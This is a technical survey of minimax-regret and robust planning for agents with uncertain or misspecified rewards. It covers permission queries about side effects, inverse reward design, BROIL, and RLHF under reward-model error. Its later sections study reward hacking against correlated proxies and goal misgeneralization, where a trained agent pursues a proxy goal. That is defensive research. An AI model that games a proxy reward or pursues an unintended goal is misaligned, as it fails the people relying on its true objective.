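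Suppose a driver wants to take road Y because it passes a canyon, but the device chooses road X because it is shorter. If the driver only tells the device to take Y, it may join Y and switch back to X as soon as it can. If the driver also mentions the canyon, the device can infer that seeing it is valuable and stay on Y until the car passes the canyon.

Optimal action advice fits easily into Regan and Boutilier's constraint generation. In their mixed-integer program, the variable I(s, a) represents the rival's choice of action a in state s. The rival is always the best policy under the adversarial reward, so the planner can enforce the advice by setting I(s, a) to 1. The reward functions that agree with the advice need not form a region with flat sides, but the program still finds the worst of them exactly. Gain-risk advice requires one more binary variable for each state, to identify the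 state with the lowest value.

### What advice did in the tests

Benavent and Zanuttini simulated users in 50 random MDPs with 20 to 50 states. The agent knew only that the rewards of two thirds of the states lay between −1,000 and 1,000. The user either gave all the relevant advice about the first policy at once, or gave one piece at a time and saw a new policy after each. When the user gave one piece at a time, Benavent and Zanuttini chose the state it should concern using Regan and Boutilier's two rules for choosing bound queries.

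Bound queries were better at reducing max regret, but advice was better at reducing true regret, the loss under the user's own reward function. Advice about what to do in the current state improves the policy for that user but rules out few of the reward functions that other users might have. An agent that asks until max regret is low may therefore keep asking long after its policy is good for the user.

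Max regret was higher with advice than without it. Advice only removes reward functions, so it cannot raise max regret if the calculation is exact and the planner optimises and measures max regret from the same starting states. The increase may come from using different starting states for optimising and measuring, so it is weak evidence that advice makes a guarantee worse.

Advice worked better when the user saw the new policy after each correction. Fewer than ten pieces of advice, given one at a time, led to lower true regret than an average of 17 optimal actions given all at once. If the user could give advice only once, gain-risk advice was much more useful than optimal actions alone.

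These results depended on the type of problem. On small grids, knowing the hoped-for outcome added almost nothing, because the best action nearly always leads to the obvious next square. In a diamond-shaped problem, where every short route to the goal passes through one state of unknown reward, advice given one piece at a time did badly because the selection rules rarely selected anything beyond the route the agent was already taking. Gain-risk advice given all at once did very well there, because the agent could tell from it which direction the user had in mind.

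### Permission to change things

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) study a robot that knows its task exactly but not everything it must leave alone. They describe each state by its features, such as the robot's position, whether each door is open and whether each carpet is clean. The robot knows that it may change some features (free) and must not change others (locked), but it doesn't know whether it may change the rest.

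Until the user gives permission, the robot treats every unknown feature as locked. Planning is then the usual linear program over occupancy frequencies, with the added constraint that f(s, a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. A very large penalty in the reward function could have much the same effect. With ten unknown features, there would then be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate reward functions, one for each way of dividing the features into free and locked.

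The robot may interrupt the user once, to ask about k features. Suppose it has to reach a switch and has four routes:

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Over the carpet | Carpet | −4 |
| Through the door, moving a box | Door and box | −6 |
| Through the door, around the box | Door | −7 |
| Along a corridor | None | −12 |

Let q be the set of features the robot asks about and C the set that the user would allow it to change. After the answer, the robot can use only the features in both sets. Write u(q, C) for the value of the best policy it can then follow. The max regret of the question is

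Max regret(q) = max over q′ and C of [ u(q′, C) − u(q, C) ]

where q′ is any other set of k features. If the robot can ask about only one feature and picks the door, the worst case is that only the carpet is free. Asking about the carpet would have led to −4, but the robot has to take the corridor for −12, so the max regret is 8. Asking about the box also has a max regret of 8. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that only the door is free, and the max regret is −7 + 12 = 5. The robot should ask about the carpet. With k = 2, it should ask about the carpet and the door, which has a max regret of only 1.

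Regret here compares one question with another of the same size, not with full knowledge of what the user allows. A question with zero max regret may still leave the robot far from the best policy. For example, if the only good route needs permission for three features and k is 2, no question can cover all three, so the route doesn't count towards regret.

### Narrowing the questions

The robot should never ask about a feature that it would not change even if it could. Zhang and colleagues find the worthwhile features by planning repeatedly. Their algorithm first treats all unknown features as free to change and finds the best policy, which in the example crosses the carpet. It then locks the carpet and plans again, which adds the door and the box to the worthwhile features. It keeps locking combinations of the features found so far until no new ones appear. The robot would therefore never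 ask about a second door that no good route uses. The policies the algorithm collects are the nondominated ones, since each is best under some set of permissions.

Many combinations need no planning. For example, locking the door or the box cannot change the best policy while the carpet is free. The algorithm plans for four of the eight combinations in this example, and for five of 16 in the paper's example, which has four relevant features. The worst case is still exponential, but in the number of relevant features rather than unknown ones.

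The nondominated policies also simplify the calculation of max regret. The adversary picks a nondominated policy that changes at most k unknown features, makes exactly those features free and locks the rest, so the planner doesn't have to search over all pairs of q′ and C.

Zhang and colleagues then avoid checking every possible question. Suppose the search checks the door first. The adversary replies with the carpet route, so the search adds the carpet to a pool of features to consider. Asking about the box cannot be better than asking about the door, because neither would help against the carpet route. The search checks the carpet next, and the adversary replies with a route that needs only the door, which is already in the pool. Every adversarial policy now uses only features in the pool. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best question from such a pool is the best overall, so the search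 never has to evaluate the box.

### The navigation tests

In each of their 1,500 trials, a robot crossed a 6 × 6 grid from one corner to the opposite one, with ten carpets in random places. Each carpet was an unknown feature. Each square without a carpet carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, and carpeted squares carried none. One route along the edges never had carpets, so the robot always had a safe policy.

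Zhang and colleagues rescaled max regret so that the best question scored 0 and a useless one scored 1. Their method matched exhaustive search wherever they could compare the two, and was faster as k grew. When all ten carpets are relevant, exhaustive search has to consider 45 questions for k = 2 and 210 for k = 4. The paper reports the running time of exhaustive search only up to k = 3.

They also tried a greedy method adapted from work by Viappiani and Boutilier on product recommendations. It repeatedly adds the features of the policy with the largest regret, as long as they fit within k. This can use too many questions on one attractive route. Suppose the best route needs carpets 1 and 2, a detour that is worse by 0.1 needs only carpet 1, and a slightly worse route elsewhere needs only carpet 3. With two features to ask about, the greedy method picks 1 and 2. Asking about 1 and 3 would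 risk losing only 0.1 and leave the robot another route to try if carpet 1 turned out to be locked.

In the tests, the greedy method did almost as well as the exact one for small k and fell behind as k increased, with the largest gap at k = 4 and ten relevant carpets. When k was close to ten, even random questions worked well, because there was little left to choose. The minimax-regret questions also had lower expected regret than the greedy ones when each carpet had a moderate probability of being free. No question helped much when almost every carpet was locked, and the greedy method did just as well if almost all were free.

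With this approach, the robot stays safe even if the planner uses a shortcut and asks a poor question. It still avoids everything it has no permission to change, but takes a longer route. This guarantee covers only the features in the model. If nobody has included the cat as a feature, the robot will not ask about leaving the door open for it.

### When no safe policy is known

The 2018 method needs a safe policy to improve on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) starts without one. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy that reaches the goal or proves that none exists. The aim is to minimize the expected number of questions, regardless of the quality of the policy. Calculating this expectation requires a probability that each feature is free, so the criterion is no longer minimax regret.

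In their example, one route changes features 1 and 2 and another changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6. A robot that pursues the route most likely to be allowed starts with feature 2 or 3 and asks 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 reduces the average to 1.7, because both routes change that feature and a refusal ends the search.

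Their method looks for questions that make progress towards either conclusion. To prove that no safe policy exists, the robot needs a locked feature on every route. To prove that one does exist, it needs a free feature in every minimal set that would block all the routes. Here these sets are feature 1 alone, and features 2 and 3 together. The method scores each feature by the share of routes and blocking sets that it can expect to settle:

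Feature 1: 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75

Feature 2 or 3: 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5

The robot therefore asks about feature 1. This score can be misleading if one conclusion is much more likely than the other. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, it still ranks feature 1 first, and the robot asks 2.71 questions on average. Another score, which estimates how many questions remain under each conclusion, takes more computation but ranks feature 2 first and lowers the average to 2.09.

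In tests on grids with 10 to 14 carpets, the robot asked close to the fewest possible questions when it used either score to choose them. Finding the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, and the two scores took much less computation. As in Wang and Boutilier's work, a bad prior leads to unnecessary questions but does no other harm, because the robot acts only with explicit permission.

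### How many questions, and for which policies

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* objects that the usual minimax-regret approach bounds the loss after the questions have been answered, but gives no advance limit on how many questions are needed to reach a chosen bound. Such a limit would help anyone planning to question real people estimate how long it will take.

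The objection applies to rules like current solution, which choose each question based on the remaining regret, but not to halve largest gap or interactive value iteration, which both limit the number of questions in advance. Such a limit can still be too high to be useful. In the server problem, halving every gap once takes 900 questions, several times as many as the current solution rule needed in total.

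The paper's other objection is that a regret bound is specific to one set of policies. Suppose a hospital network judges policies by life years gained and by fairness, with unknown weights w on life years and 1 − w on fairness. If one policy scores 8 on both and the only alternative scores 7 on both, the first is best for every w, so its max regret is 0 before anyone has answered a question about the weights. If a new policy then becomes available that scores 12 on life years and 2 on fairness, the first policy's max regret rises to 4, and the network has to start asking about the weights.

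Minimax regret can guard against this if the planner measures it over a wide enough range of imaginary outcomes. Suppose the weights form a vector u of length 1, and the available outcomes are all the vectors of length 1 with no negative entries. The best outcome is then u itself, with a value of 1. If the planner picks û instead, its regret is

1 − û·u = ½ ‖û − u‖²

Each possible set of weights has a different best outcome, so the planner cannot get low regret without learning the weights. To learn them to within 0.05, it has to reduce maximum regret to 0.00125.

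In simulations with six weights, the paper's own method needed fewer questions than this version of minimax regret. The paper's method first asks questions that cut the region of possible weights near its centre, then eliminates candidates by sorting small samples of them. The comparison measures how quickly each method learns all the weights. It doesn't show which would find a good policy sooner from a fixed set, the case where regret saves the most effort. In Regan and Boutilier's random MDPs, regret reached zero while most of the uncertainty about the rewards remained. Learning all the weights makes sense for heart transplants because donor supply and medical practice keep changing the available policies.

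### Forty questions to 26 people

The same paper reports a 2026 study in which people compared pairs of outcomes for the whole transplant system. Six measures described each outcome, including life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. Respondents could also say that a pair was too close to call. The 26 people who finished answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74. The study excluded those who dropped out, which they did after 8.3 questions on average.

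Everyone who finished then answered ten more random questions. The weights learned for each person predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% without the pairs that people found too close to call. Many of the errors were near ties. Counting a prediction as correct whenever the two outcomes differed by at most 0.1 on the learned scale raised the 80.0% to 93.6%. Language models that also read people's written explanations predicted their answers no better than the weights did.

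Even after about 40 questions, roughly one in five clear preferences disagreed with the learned weights. Some of the disagreement may come from people whose values do not combine in the way the model assumes, and some from careless or inconsistent answers. Either way, this is a problem for any method that treats an answer as a hard constraint.

### Mistaken answers

As with bound queries, a wrong answer in interactive value iteration can exclude the true reward function undetected, because the method poses a question only when both answers are possible. Such mistakes are hard to avoid in a long session. If each of 40 answers had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all of them would be right only about 13% of the time.

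The transplant paper's remedy is a margin of error. If someone prefers outcome x to outcome y, the planner concludes only that

w·x ≥ w·y − δ

where w is the vector of weights and δ is the largest error it expects. The true weights then stay in the set as long as every mistake is smaller than δ.

The margin makes each answer less informative. In the act-or-stay example, where x lies between −1 and 10, asking whether x is at least 0 removed all the regret. With a margin of 0.5, a yes shows only that x is at least −0.5, which leaves a minimax regret of 0.48, while a no leaves 0.33. After a yes, the planner can ask whether x is at least 0.5. A second yes would show that x is at least 0 and remove the remaining regret.

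Errors can also build up when a planner combines answers. If a person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and each answer could be wrong by up to δ, X may be worse than Z by up to 2δ. An inference from many answers can multiply the error further. The paper limits this by having the planner reject inferences whose total multiplier exceeds a chosen number B, which keeps the added loss below Bδ. The planner then rules out fewer options in each round, and the original limit on the number of questions is no longer guaranteed.

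In simulations with noisy answers, the paper's method had 30% less error than a rival method that needed about as many questions when answers were exact. At the highest noise level, its error still reached about 0.35, against a target of 0.05. A margin doesn't help with large mistakes, such as clicking the wrong option in an easy comparison. Bayesian methods can handle these because an answer makes some reward functions less likely without excluding them. But they require a prior and a model of how people make mistakes, and they generally don't provide a worst-case guarantee.

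When a robot asks for permission, a mistaken yes can do much more harm than a mistaken no. If a user wrongly says that the robot must not touch a box, the robot takes a longer route, but if the user wrongly says that it may, the robot can break whatever is inside. A user who isn't sure can limit the harm by saying no.

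## 2017 to 2026: regret criteria in work on misspecified rewards

The planner in an IRMDP starts with a set of possible reward functions, but a designer usually writes only one, which may be wrong in situations the designer never considered. Since 2017 researchers have found several ways to turn one such function, or a few demonstrations, into a set of possible reward functions. Most of their methods then maximise worst-case value or compare the agent's policy with a fixed baseline, and only a few use minimax regret.

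### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function only on maps with dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which the function does not penalise, and drives through it.

Their robot instead treats the written function as evidence of what she wanted. They assume that a designer tends to write a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Let φ be the amount of each terrain that the robot can expect to cross in training when it follows the written function. If the true weights on the terrains are w, the probability that she writes this function is proportional to

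exp(β w·φ)

where a larger β means a more competent designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each w is. Because the training maps contain no lava, the lava entry in φ is zero whatever function she writes, and the weight on lava has no effect on the calculation. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, even if the written function happens to give lava a definite value.

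To plan, the robot draws a sample of weight vectors w₁, w₂, … from this distribution and picks the trajectory ξ with the best worst case:

max over ξ of [ min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ) ]

This is maximin over a short list of reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the worst sample separately at each step, which is more pessimistic but worked substantially better. They suggest that a small sample may include a bad weight for each terrain but no single reward function that gives all of them bad weights.

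The robot reliably avoided lava on simple maps where it could sense each type of terrain directly. It also avoided squares that looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. It did worse when it relied on a classifier that had never seen lava to label each square as dirt, grass or target. A more basic limitation is that avoiding everything unfamiliar also means avoiding good things, such as a pot of gold.

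### Lava and grass under minimax regret

A small grid shows how minimax regret would treat the same samples. The bottom row contains the robot's starting square, a red square of unknown terrain, and the target. The top row is three squares of grass. The robot can go straight across the red square or go around it over the grass. The target has a reward of 10 and each square of grass has a reward of −1. The robot's three sampled reward functions assign the red square −5, −1 and 8.

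| Route | Red worth −5 | Red worth −1 | Red worth 8 | Worst value | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 5 | 9 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Round over the grass | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

The robot crosses the grass under inverse reward design but goes straight under minimax regret. Its regret is at most 2 if it goes straight, but could be 11 if it crosses the grass. If the robot can randomise, it minimises its maximum expected regret by going straight with probability 11/13, which lowers that maximum to about 1.7.

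This is not obviously an improvement. If the red square might be deadly, with a value of −100 instead of −5, going straight has a maximum regret of 97, and a robot that cannot randomise takes the grass. But a robot that can randomise crosses the red square with probability 11/108, about one in ten, because this reduces its maximum regret from 11 to 9.9. A designer who would never accept that risk should use maximin or forbid the square outright, which was the approach taken with the robots that asked permission to cross carpets.

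Both worst-case criteria also depend on how the sampled rewards are scaled. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves its best policy unchanged, but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that it multiplies every policy's regret by ten.

Maximin is also sensitive to constants that don't affect the difference in value between routes. Suppose the target is worth −20 instead of 10 in the sample where red is worth 8. Going straight is then worth −12 in that sample, and the grass route is worth −23. Both routes reach the target, so the gap between them is still 11 and the regrets don't change. But this sample is now the worst case for both routes, so the maximin robot switches to going straight.

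Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and concluded that "rewards need a reference point". They tried subtracting the value of the starting position, the value of the behaviour seen in training, or the quantity

cᵢ = log Σ exp( wᵢ·φ(ξ) ), where the sum runs over all trajectories

The last of these comes close to minimax regret, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum. If the grid's two routes are the only trajectories, the largest shortfalls from cᵢ are 2.13 for going straight and 11.00 for the grass, almost the same as the maximum regrets. But in the paper's tests, the behaviour seen in training worked best as the reference point, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The main measure was how often the robot entered lava, so finding gold did not improve the score.

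No reference point helps if the set of reward functions is too large. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that an agent often cannot usefully minimise worst-case regret over a very large set unless it can learn more about its objective. For example, suppose the set contains both a reward function and its negative, and regret is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst achievable values. A policy that loses a share q of that gap under one function loses 1 − q under the other, so every policy has a maximum regret of at least one half.

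### Guarding against the worst few per cent

Brown and colleagues use a criterion between expected value and the worst case. Their method, Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL), starts from a probability distribution over reward functions, which it can infer from demonstrations. Let ψ be some measure of how well a policy does under a given reward function. BROIL maximises

λ × mean of ψ + (1 − λ) × CVaR of ψ, with λ between 0 and 1

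CVaR (conditional value at risk) at level α = 0.95 is the average of ψ over the worst 5% of reward functions, weighted by probability. ψ can be the policy's value, or its value minus the demonstrator's. With the second choice, BROIL guards against high baseline regret, the loss relative to one fixed comparison policy.

Suppose that in the grid the demonstrator went round over the grass. Going straight then gains −2, 2 or 11 relative to the demonstrator. If these gains have probabilities of 2%, 68% and 30%, the worst 5% is made up of the 2% chance of losing 2 and a 3% chance of gaining 2. The average over that 5% is a gain of 0.4, so with λ = 0 the robot goes straight. If the chance of losing 2 were 5%, the average would be −2 and the robot would take the grass. Under a strict worst-case criterion, the robot would take the grass however small that chance was.

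BROIL finds the best policy with a linear program. For sampled reward functions with probabilities pᵢ, it chooses occupancy frequencies f in F and a number σ to maximise

λ Σ pᵢ ψᵢ + (1 − λ) [ σ − Σ pᵢ max(0, σ − ψᵢ) / (1 − α) ]

Here ψᵢ, the policy's performance under sample i, is linear in f. The optimal σ is the cutoff for the tail of worst outcomes, and only samples with performance below it contribute to the last sum. Replacing the max with an extra variable for each sample makes the whole program linear. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

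One test concerns a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing costs little on average but carries a small risk of very expensive damage, which grows as the machine ages through four states. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, it sometimes replaces parts in the second and third states and always in the fourth. Policies with λ between 0 and 1 give up a little expected return for a large improvement in the tail.

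In another test, a single demonstration crosses only white squares, so the penalty for red squares is uncertain. With λ = 0, the robot avoided red completely when BROIL minimised baseline regret, but took a short cut through a red square when BROIL used the policy's own value instead. Under some sampled rewards, white squares also carry a large penalty, so a short path has the better worst case. Large penalties on white squares matter less for baseline regret because they also lower the demonstrator's value. Both versions did better than two earlier imitation learning methods, one based on maximin and one that ignores risk.

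This linear program requires known dynamics and a finite set of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to continuous states and unknown dynamics by improving the policy in small steps.

### What a fixed baseline makes easy

Baseline regret also has a worst-case version, which needs no probabilities. Let h be the baseline's occupancy frequencies. Then

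Max baseline regret(f) = max over r in 𝓡 of ( r·h − r·f )

Regan and Boutilier's max regret uses the best achievable value, V*(r), instead of r·h, and the convexity of V* makes the adversary's problem hard. With a fixed baseline, the bracketed expression is linear in r, so the adversary's problem is a linear program. The planner's whole problem is also a linear program, the same as Xu and Mannor's for nondominated policies but with one rival instead of thousands.

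The smallest max baseline regret is never positive, since the planner can always copy the baseline. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline under every reward function in the set. But the planner loses the guarantee that no other policy is better by more than δ. In the grid, if the baseline is the grass route, the robot stays on the grass because going straight would be worse when red is worth −5, even though going straight might earn 11 more. If the baseline goes straight, so does the robot. With only two routes, the robot keeps the baseline route unless the other is at least as good under every sample.

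A fixed baseline no longer makes the problem easy when the dynamics are uncertain. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proved in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) that it is NP-hard to find the transition probabilities that make a given policy perform worst relative to a baseline, even if the errors for different state-action pairs are independent. The adversary has to choose one set of probabilities that is bad for the new policy and good for the baseline, and the two policies may share many transitions. If the planner knows the baseline's transitions exactly, the baseline's value is a constant, and the problem becomes ordinary worst-case planning, which is tractable. Their approximate algorithm treats the baseline's transitions as known exactly even when they are not. They argue that this is often reasonable, because a company that has been following the baseline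 usually has plenty of data about it.

Both policies need to be evaluated under the same model, because otherwise a test can reject a policy that is better under every model. Suppose a new policy earns 1 today and the baseline earns 0, and tomorrow both earn either 10 or −10, depending on the same unknown transition. The new policy is better by 1 in either case, but a common safety test rejects it because its worst case, −9, is below the baseline's best case, 10.

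Randomising can also help. In one of their examples, the baseline earns 2 under model A and 1 under model B. One alternative earns 3 under A and 1 under B, and another earns 2 under both. Neither guarantees an improvement, because the first only matches the baseline under B and the second only matches it under A. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the alternatives improves on the baseline by 1/2 on average under both models.

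### Rewards correlated with a proxy

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), the designer supplies a proxy reward function and a reference policy that behaves acceptably. The reward set contains every possible true reward function whose correlation with the proxy equals a chosen number c, measured over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The agent maximises its worst-case value over this set.

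To find the worst case, scale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and do the same for the true reward. Every reward function in the set is then c times the proxy plus √(1 − c²) times some other function that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If a policy's average proxy reward is m, the proxy part contributes cm. The adversary chooses the other function to be low wherever the policy goes more often than the reference policy does. This gives

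Worst value = cm − √(1 − c²) × √(χ² − m²)

where χ² measures how far the policy's occupancy frequencies are from those of the reference policy.

Suppose c is 0.6. A policy with m = 1 and χ² = 2 has a worst value of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is below the reference policy's value of 0. A policy with m = 0.8 and χ² = 0.8 has a worst value of 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.16, so the agent prefers it even though its proxy reward is lower.

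Liu and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, and they use worst-case value because of this definition. Every reward function in their set gives the reference policy the same value, so maximising worst-case value is the same as minimising maximum baseline regret with the reference policy as the baseline. Fixing the mean and standard deviation also removes the arbitrary constants and scales that caused problems in inverse reward design.

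Minimax regret could not rank policies on this reward set. The correlation doesn't limit rewards in situations that the reference policy never visits, so a rival policy that visited them could earn any amount, and every policy's max regret would be infinite. An agent that maximizes worst-case value would just avoid those situations, because their rewards could also be arbitrarily low.

The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a small tomato-watering game and language-model training. Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, which maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Their method had higher worst-case returns, the quantity it maximises, and was competitive on true reward. A fairer test of robustness drew 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlation levels for the traffic and pandemic problems. Their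 method had a higher average return and lower variance than ORPO over a wide range of levels, though the difference in average return shrank when the correlation was low.

ORPO did badly partly because of how its developers had trained it. Both methods use a neural network to estimate where the agent goes more often than the reference policy. ORPO updated this network too rarely, and its agents still visited situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the network more improved ORPO's worst-case returns.

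The user also has to choose the correlation c. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. If the true correlation is lower than the chosen value, the true reward lies outside the set and the guarantee fails.

### Repairing a reward function

A designer can also try to correct the errors in a proxy instead of planning around them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction to the written reward. In each round, their algorithm trains a policy on the corrected reward, and a person compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy. The algorithm then updates the correction. The update is designed to leave the reward unchanged where the proxy already ranks a pair of trajectories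 correctly. Where the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the update favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one. This suits proxies that give too much reward to some bad behaviour.

One version of the algorithm keeps the set of policies that may still be optimal given the answers so far, a statistical counterpart of the list of nondominated policies. If the reference policy and the current policy are both in the set, and the person's preference between them is uncertain enough, the algorithm asks about that pair. Otherwise it picks the two policies in the set whose comparison is most uncertain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that this version's total regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T. This is a learner's regret, and the algorithm never calculates a policy's max regret.

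Computing the set is intractable for complicated reward functions, so the experiments could not use it. The tested version always compares the current policy with the reference policy. A separate theorem shows that once the policy trained this way stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem assumes that answers are error-free and reflect how far each trajectory falls short of optimal behaviour.

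In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering, the repaired rewards led to better policies than the reference policy. After two updates, the method did much better than every alternative except in the traffic problem, where it tied with one that learned a reward function from scratch. In the insulin problem, however, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

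### Minimax regret over rewards that fit a demonstration

Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, apply minimax regret to imitation learning. Inverse reinforcement learning usually picks the reward function that best explains a demonstration and trains the agent to maximize it, but that function may miss part of the task. Zhou and Li instead keep every reward function under which the demonstration does well enough, and look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret over that set.

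In the paper's example, an agent must have at least an even chance of visiting each of two states within five steps. It chooses between two actions at the start, and it succeeds if it takes one of them with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.7. The reward function that best explains the demonstration gives reward for only one of the states. An agent trained on this function always takes the same action and reaches the other state less than a quarter of the time. If the set of reward functions also includes some that explain the demonstration less well, the minimax-regret policy randomizes between the two actions and completes the task.

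Zhou and Li prove that the policy avoids failure if two conditions hold. First, some reward functions in the set must separate success from failure by a wide enough margin. Second, some policy must succeed under all of those functions and have low regret under the misleading ones. The agent cannot check either condition because nobody knows which functions are misleading.

For larger problems, the method trains a second policy to maximize the adversarial reward and uses the gap between the two policies' returns under that reward as the regret. If the second policy is poorly trained, this underestimates the regret. In experiments, the method still outperformed standard imitation learning on complex tasks with few demonstrations.

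### Choosing environments instead of rewards

Zhou and Li took the idea of a second policy from a training method in which an adversary picks the environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses that kind of adversary against a different failure. A simulated mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to go to the corner, and then ignore cheese placed elsewhere. The reward function is correct, but few training mazes distinguish the intended goal of finding the cheese from the proxy goal of reaching the corner.

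A maze is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy goal in it can lose a substantial amount of true reward. If 1% of training mazes are distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the highest average return may therefore produce this mouse. The first theorem shows more generally that when the share of distinguishing mazes is no larger than the training error ε, some policy within ε of optimal in training pursues the proxy goal after deployment and does badly.

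Under minimax expected regret, an adversary chooses the mazes in which the agent's expected regret is highest. Against the corner-seeking mouse, it would choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of optimal for every distribution of the mazes covered by training. The guarantee is this strong because the agent can see the maze, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them and the minimax regret is zero. An agent in an IRMDP cannot see which reward function is true, so it usually has to accept some regret. The theorem also requires the reward function to be right in the unusual mazes, where designers tend to make mistakes.

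The experiments compared training on randomly drawn mazes with two methods that replay mazes with high estimated regret. The simpler method, PLR, replays only mazes it has drawn, while ACCEL also makes small edits to them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents only on distinguishing mazes.

| Task | Share needed with random mazes | Regret-based methods |
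|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | About 10% | All worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese usually on a dish | About 1% | Worked at shares where random mazes failed |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL worked at 0.001% with exact regret, but did worse than random mazes with estimated regret |

With exact regret, ACCEL worked in all three tasks at every tested nonzero share of distinguishing training mazes. When the share was zero, it worked only if its edits could create such mazes.

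Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return in each maze, which is rarely known outside simple games. The practical estimator takes the highest return the agent has achieved in that maze and subtracts its current average. This estimator failed in the task with keys and chests. Most training mazes have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing mazes have ten keys and three chests, and agents seldom open all the chests by chance. If an agent has never opened more than one of the three chests and still opens one on average, its estimated regret is 0, although it leaves two chests unopened. The adversary then fails to select the mazes that the agent most needs to practise.

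### Training language models from preferences

Few methods for training language models use minimax regret. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers who allow for errors in the reward model typically train several and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists the common rules for combining them as the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the reward models.

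Regret suits this kind of data in one respect, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not affect it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons between responses reveal only differences in reward. Such a constant therefore changes none of the predicted choices, but it can change what maximin chooses, as in the lava grid.

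The most direct application is by Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For each prompt, they allow the true rewards of the possible responses to differ from the learned rewards by a total of at most δ. If the model gives response i a probability of πᵢ and the learned reward is rᵢ, then

Max regret = max over i of [ rᵢ + δ(1 − πᵢ) ] − Σ πⱼ rⱼ

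The adversary applies all of δ to a single response that has a high learned reward and that the model seldom gives. The calculation is easy because answering a prompt is one decision, so the only alternatives that need to be considered are individual responses.

Suppose two responses have learned rewards of 1 and 0.5, and δ is 1. The first response could be better than the second by as much as 1.5 or worse by as much as 0.5. The minimax-regret model gives the first response with probability 1.5/2 = 0.75, as Manski's rule for dividing patients between two treatments would. A model that maximises worst-case value gives each response half the time, even though the first has a higher learned reward. If δ is 0.5 or less, the first response is certain to be at least as good, and the minimax-regret model always gives it.

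A real language model cannot set its probabilities separately for every prompt, and it has too many possible responses to list. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the maximum from a sample of responses and add a bonus to the reward during training. They measured the results with a separate "gold" reward that was not used for training. This gold reward peaked at 1.43 with their method, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for GRPO and PPO, two standard methods that treat the learned reward as correct. Maximising worst-case value reached only 0.79, so on this benchmark ignoring the uncertainty worked better than planning for the lowest possible reward.
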